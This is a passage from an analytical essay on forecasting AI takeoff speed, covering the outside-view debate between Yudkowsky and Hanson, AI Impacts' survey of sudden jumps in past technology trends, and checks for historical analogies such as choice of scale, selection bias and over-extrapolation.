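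Yudkowsky's rule is that the outside view works when the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble each other. This year's Christmas shopping easily meets that condition because it is much like previous years'. Farming and industry both left human brains unchanged, so AI looks different from them. But Hanson's list of past transitions also includes the change from growing brains to growing populations, which was at least as unusual. Cases this varied should produce a wide range of forecasts, and Yudkowsky reasonably objects that nobody could know enough to predict a doubling time as precisely as Hanson does.

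Neither man's complaint rules out the other's method. Forecasters can use several lists of precedents and see whether they agree. They can also test a causal model on a familiar case, as Hanson wants, by fitting the research equation to the first half of the chip record and using it to predict the second. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says his view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, especially important design differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

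### Sudden jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts looked for lumpy innovations in technology generally. In 2020 it reported on 37 trends, such as the length of bridges, the size of ships and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate it equalled. They called a jump large if it equalled more than a century of such progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for them to be confident of this.

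Ten events qualified, including the first atomic bombs, the George Washington Bridge (which nearly doubled the record span), the very large steamship Great Eastern, two transatlantic telegraph cables and a ceramic that superconducts at much higher temperatures than earlier materials. Just under a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and about half had a jump of some kind.

Large jumps occurred about once per thousand years of trend in this sample. At that rate, a single measure of technology would have a 1% chance of a century-sized jump in any decade. The researchers chose many of these trends because somebody suspected a sudden advance in them, so the chance for a typical measure is probably lower.

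If each measure of AI progress has a 1% chance of jumping within a decade, the chance that at least one of fifty independent measures jumps is about 39%. People track AI with a great many measures, so sudden progress on one of them is not unlikely. The 39% is only illustrative, because in practice the measures are related. A surprising result on one test is therefore much weaker evidence of an abrupt takeoff than a jump across many tests at once.

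The survey also concerns a different kind of speed from Good's loop. A bridge does not help engineers design the next bridge, and none of the ten jumps came from a product that improved its own successor. An intelligence explosion could happen without any single step large enough to count as a jump, if the steps came faster and faster. The base rate is therefore most useful against the claim that one discovery will suddenly produce a vastly more capable AI system, and it provides little evidence about a loop of many small improvements.

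The causes of the jumps also varied. The atomic bomb depended on physicists' discovery of a new source of energy, while the Great Eastern resulted mainly from a decision to build a much bigger ship, and it failed commercially. AI developers could similarly spend far more on one training run than anyone had before, which would produce a jump in ability without any change in the returns to research.

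### Disagreements about how to read history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that many disputes about AI are about history and technological change more than about the technology itself. The two political scientists examine whether human-level AI would transform society at all, a broader question than takeoff speed. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect a profound effect, with a looser group of sceptics. Each camp has a strong version, which claims near-certainty or holds that long-term prediction is hopeless, and a weaker one, which makes probabilistic claims.

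They trace the disagreement to three questions. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people would recognise it. The second is how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast technology. The third is whether innovations will arrive faster than the bottlenecks that hold them back. If bottlenecks grow faster, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress stays steady. If innovations arrive faster, each one makes the next easier and progress keeps accelerating.

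Their best example is a long dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data for one of Kurzweil's books. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-curve, but he thinks a new one always takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. Modis believes overall progress also follows an S-curve and that people today are somewhere near its middle. Kurzweil has replied that they disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take. An S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it approaches its middle, so early data cannot distinguish the two.

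The evidence from Fisher and Severini also counts against the sceptic's method of fitting S-curves. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet use and expected it to stop at about 72%, but American use has since reached around 92% and is still rising. An S-curve suits something with a natural maximum, such as a share of the population, but even there the early data gave the wrong maximum. A forecaster who applies one to all human progress has to assume that a maximum exists before estimating it.

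They conclude that answers to their three questions are "not liable to scientific proof". That seems right for the grandest answers, such as Kurzweil's claim to have found a law that began with the Big Bang, but too strong for the question about bottlenecks. For a given field, that question resembles comparing λ with β, and researchers can measure both, though imprecisely.

They cite the finding by Bloom, Jones and colleagues that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, and say transformationalists would expect it to double. The calculation is worth doing because the decline alone supports neither camp, since the chip record combines falling research productivity with an r of about 5.

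### Checks for a new analogy

The faults that recur in these seven cases suggest what to ask about an eighth, such as drug discovery or battery design.

The scale used to measure progress can determine whether it appears to be slowing, steady or accelerating. Suppose a translation program makes mistakes on 16% of sentences one year, and on 8%, 4% and 2% in the next three. Its accuracy rises by eight points, then four, then two, so progress seems to be slowing. Its error rate halves every year, which looks steady. The average number of sentences per mistake doubles every year, from about 6 to 50, which is exponential growth. All three descriptions are correct. The choice of scale also changed how progress looked in chess ratings and file compression, and it can affect whether there appears to be a sudden jump. AI Impacts judged that atomic bombs equaled thousands of years of progress in energy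 per kilogram of explosive, but found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

To check whether a conclusion depends on the choice of scale, a reader can convert the result to a second reasonable scale and see whether the conclusion still holds. If it doesn't, the better scale is the one that measures what would feed back into AI research. That scale is efficiency if AI researchers only become more numerous, but there is no agreed scale if they also become cleverer.

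Another shared problem is that several inputs grew together. If staff and computing power in a field each grew tenfold while output grew a hundredfold, the two inputs may have contributed equally, or one may have accounted for all the growth. If AI then multiplies the staff by ten while computing power stays the same, output might grow tenfold, a hundredfold or not at all, and the historical record fits all three. This is why the estimates of r for AI fall by two thirds under one assumption about chips and barely change under another.

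To check how much each input contributed, analysts can look for an episode in which the inputs changed independently. Fichte and colleagues created one by running new solvers on an old computer, and Ho and Whitfill want AI companies to create another by giving research teams different amounts of computing power. Where no such episode exists, analysts should repeat the calculation, giving all the credit to each input in turn, and report the full range of results.

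People also tend to study cases in which something remarkable happened, such as mixed-integer solvers or, more extremely, the evolution of intelligence on Earth. Hanson's list of growth modes has a similar bias, because it includes only the growth spurts that lasted and leaves out any that faded.

To check for this fault, it helps to ask whether anyone would have noticed the case if it had turned out the other way. A list compiled before the results were known is much better evidence than a list of famous successes. The problems set in the SAT competitions come close to this standard.

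Finally, forecasters often extend a curve far beyond the observed data. Fisher and Severini describe the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling. He applied the pattern to technology and then to thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and announced in their title that doomsday would fall on Friday, 13 November 2026, when the curve reaches infinity. Population growth has slowed since then. Hanson's hyperbola for world output, which fitted much worse than his modes, reached infinity in 2004.

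A good fit to past data is weak evidence that a forecast is right, particularly when the data are poor. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* points out that anyone can draw a curve through population data and call whatever doesn't fit an error. Unless the forecaster also says in advance how large the errors should be and what pattern they should follow, any curve can be said to fit. This leaves room for conflicting interpretations. Hanson finds distinct modes, while *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doubling times of 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years and treats them as one long acceleration. The list also shows doubling times lengthening after 1975, which neither interpretation would lead us to expect.

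Hiding the later part of the data is a better test, and Hanson's trial with the figures up to 1900 is a good example. It also helps to compare the number of doublings in the record with the number the forecast needs. Research effort on chips doubled about four times in 43 years. A thousandfold increase in AI researchers would be ten doublings, possibly within months, so most of the forecast lies outside the range the chip record covers.

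A forecast that extends far beyond its evidence should allow for a wider range of outcomes in both directions, not default to "no change". An Open Philanthropy report on economic growth takes seriously the objection that growth of 30% a year is far outside the observed range, but argues that growth has sped up greatly over the long run and that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another acceleration. Someone in 1700 who relied on the previous thousand years would not have predicted the Industrial Revolution.
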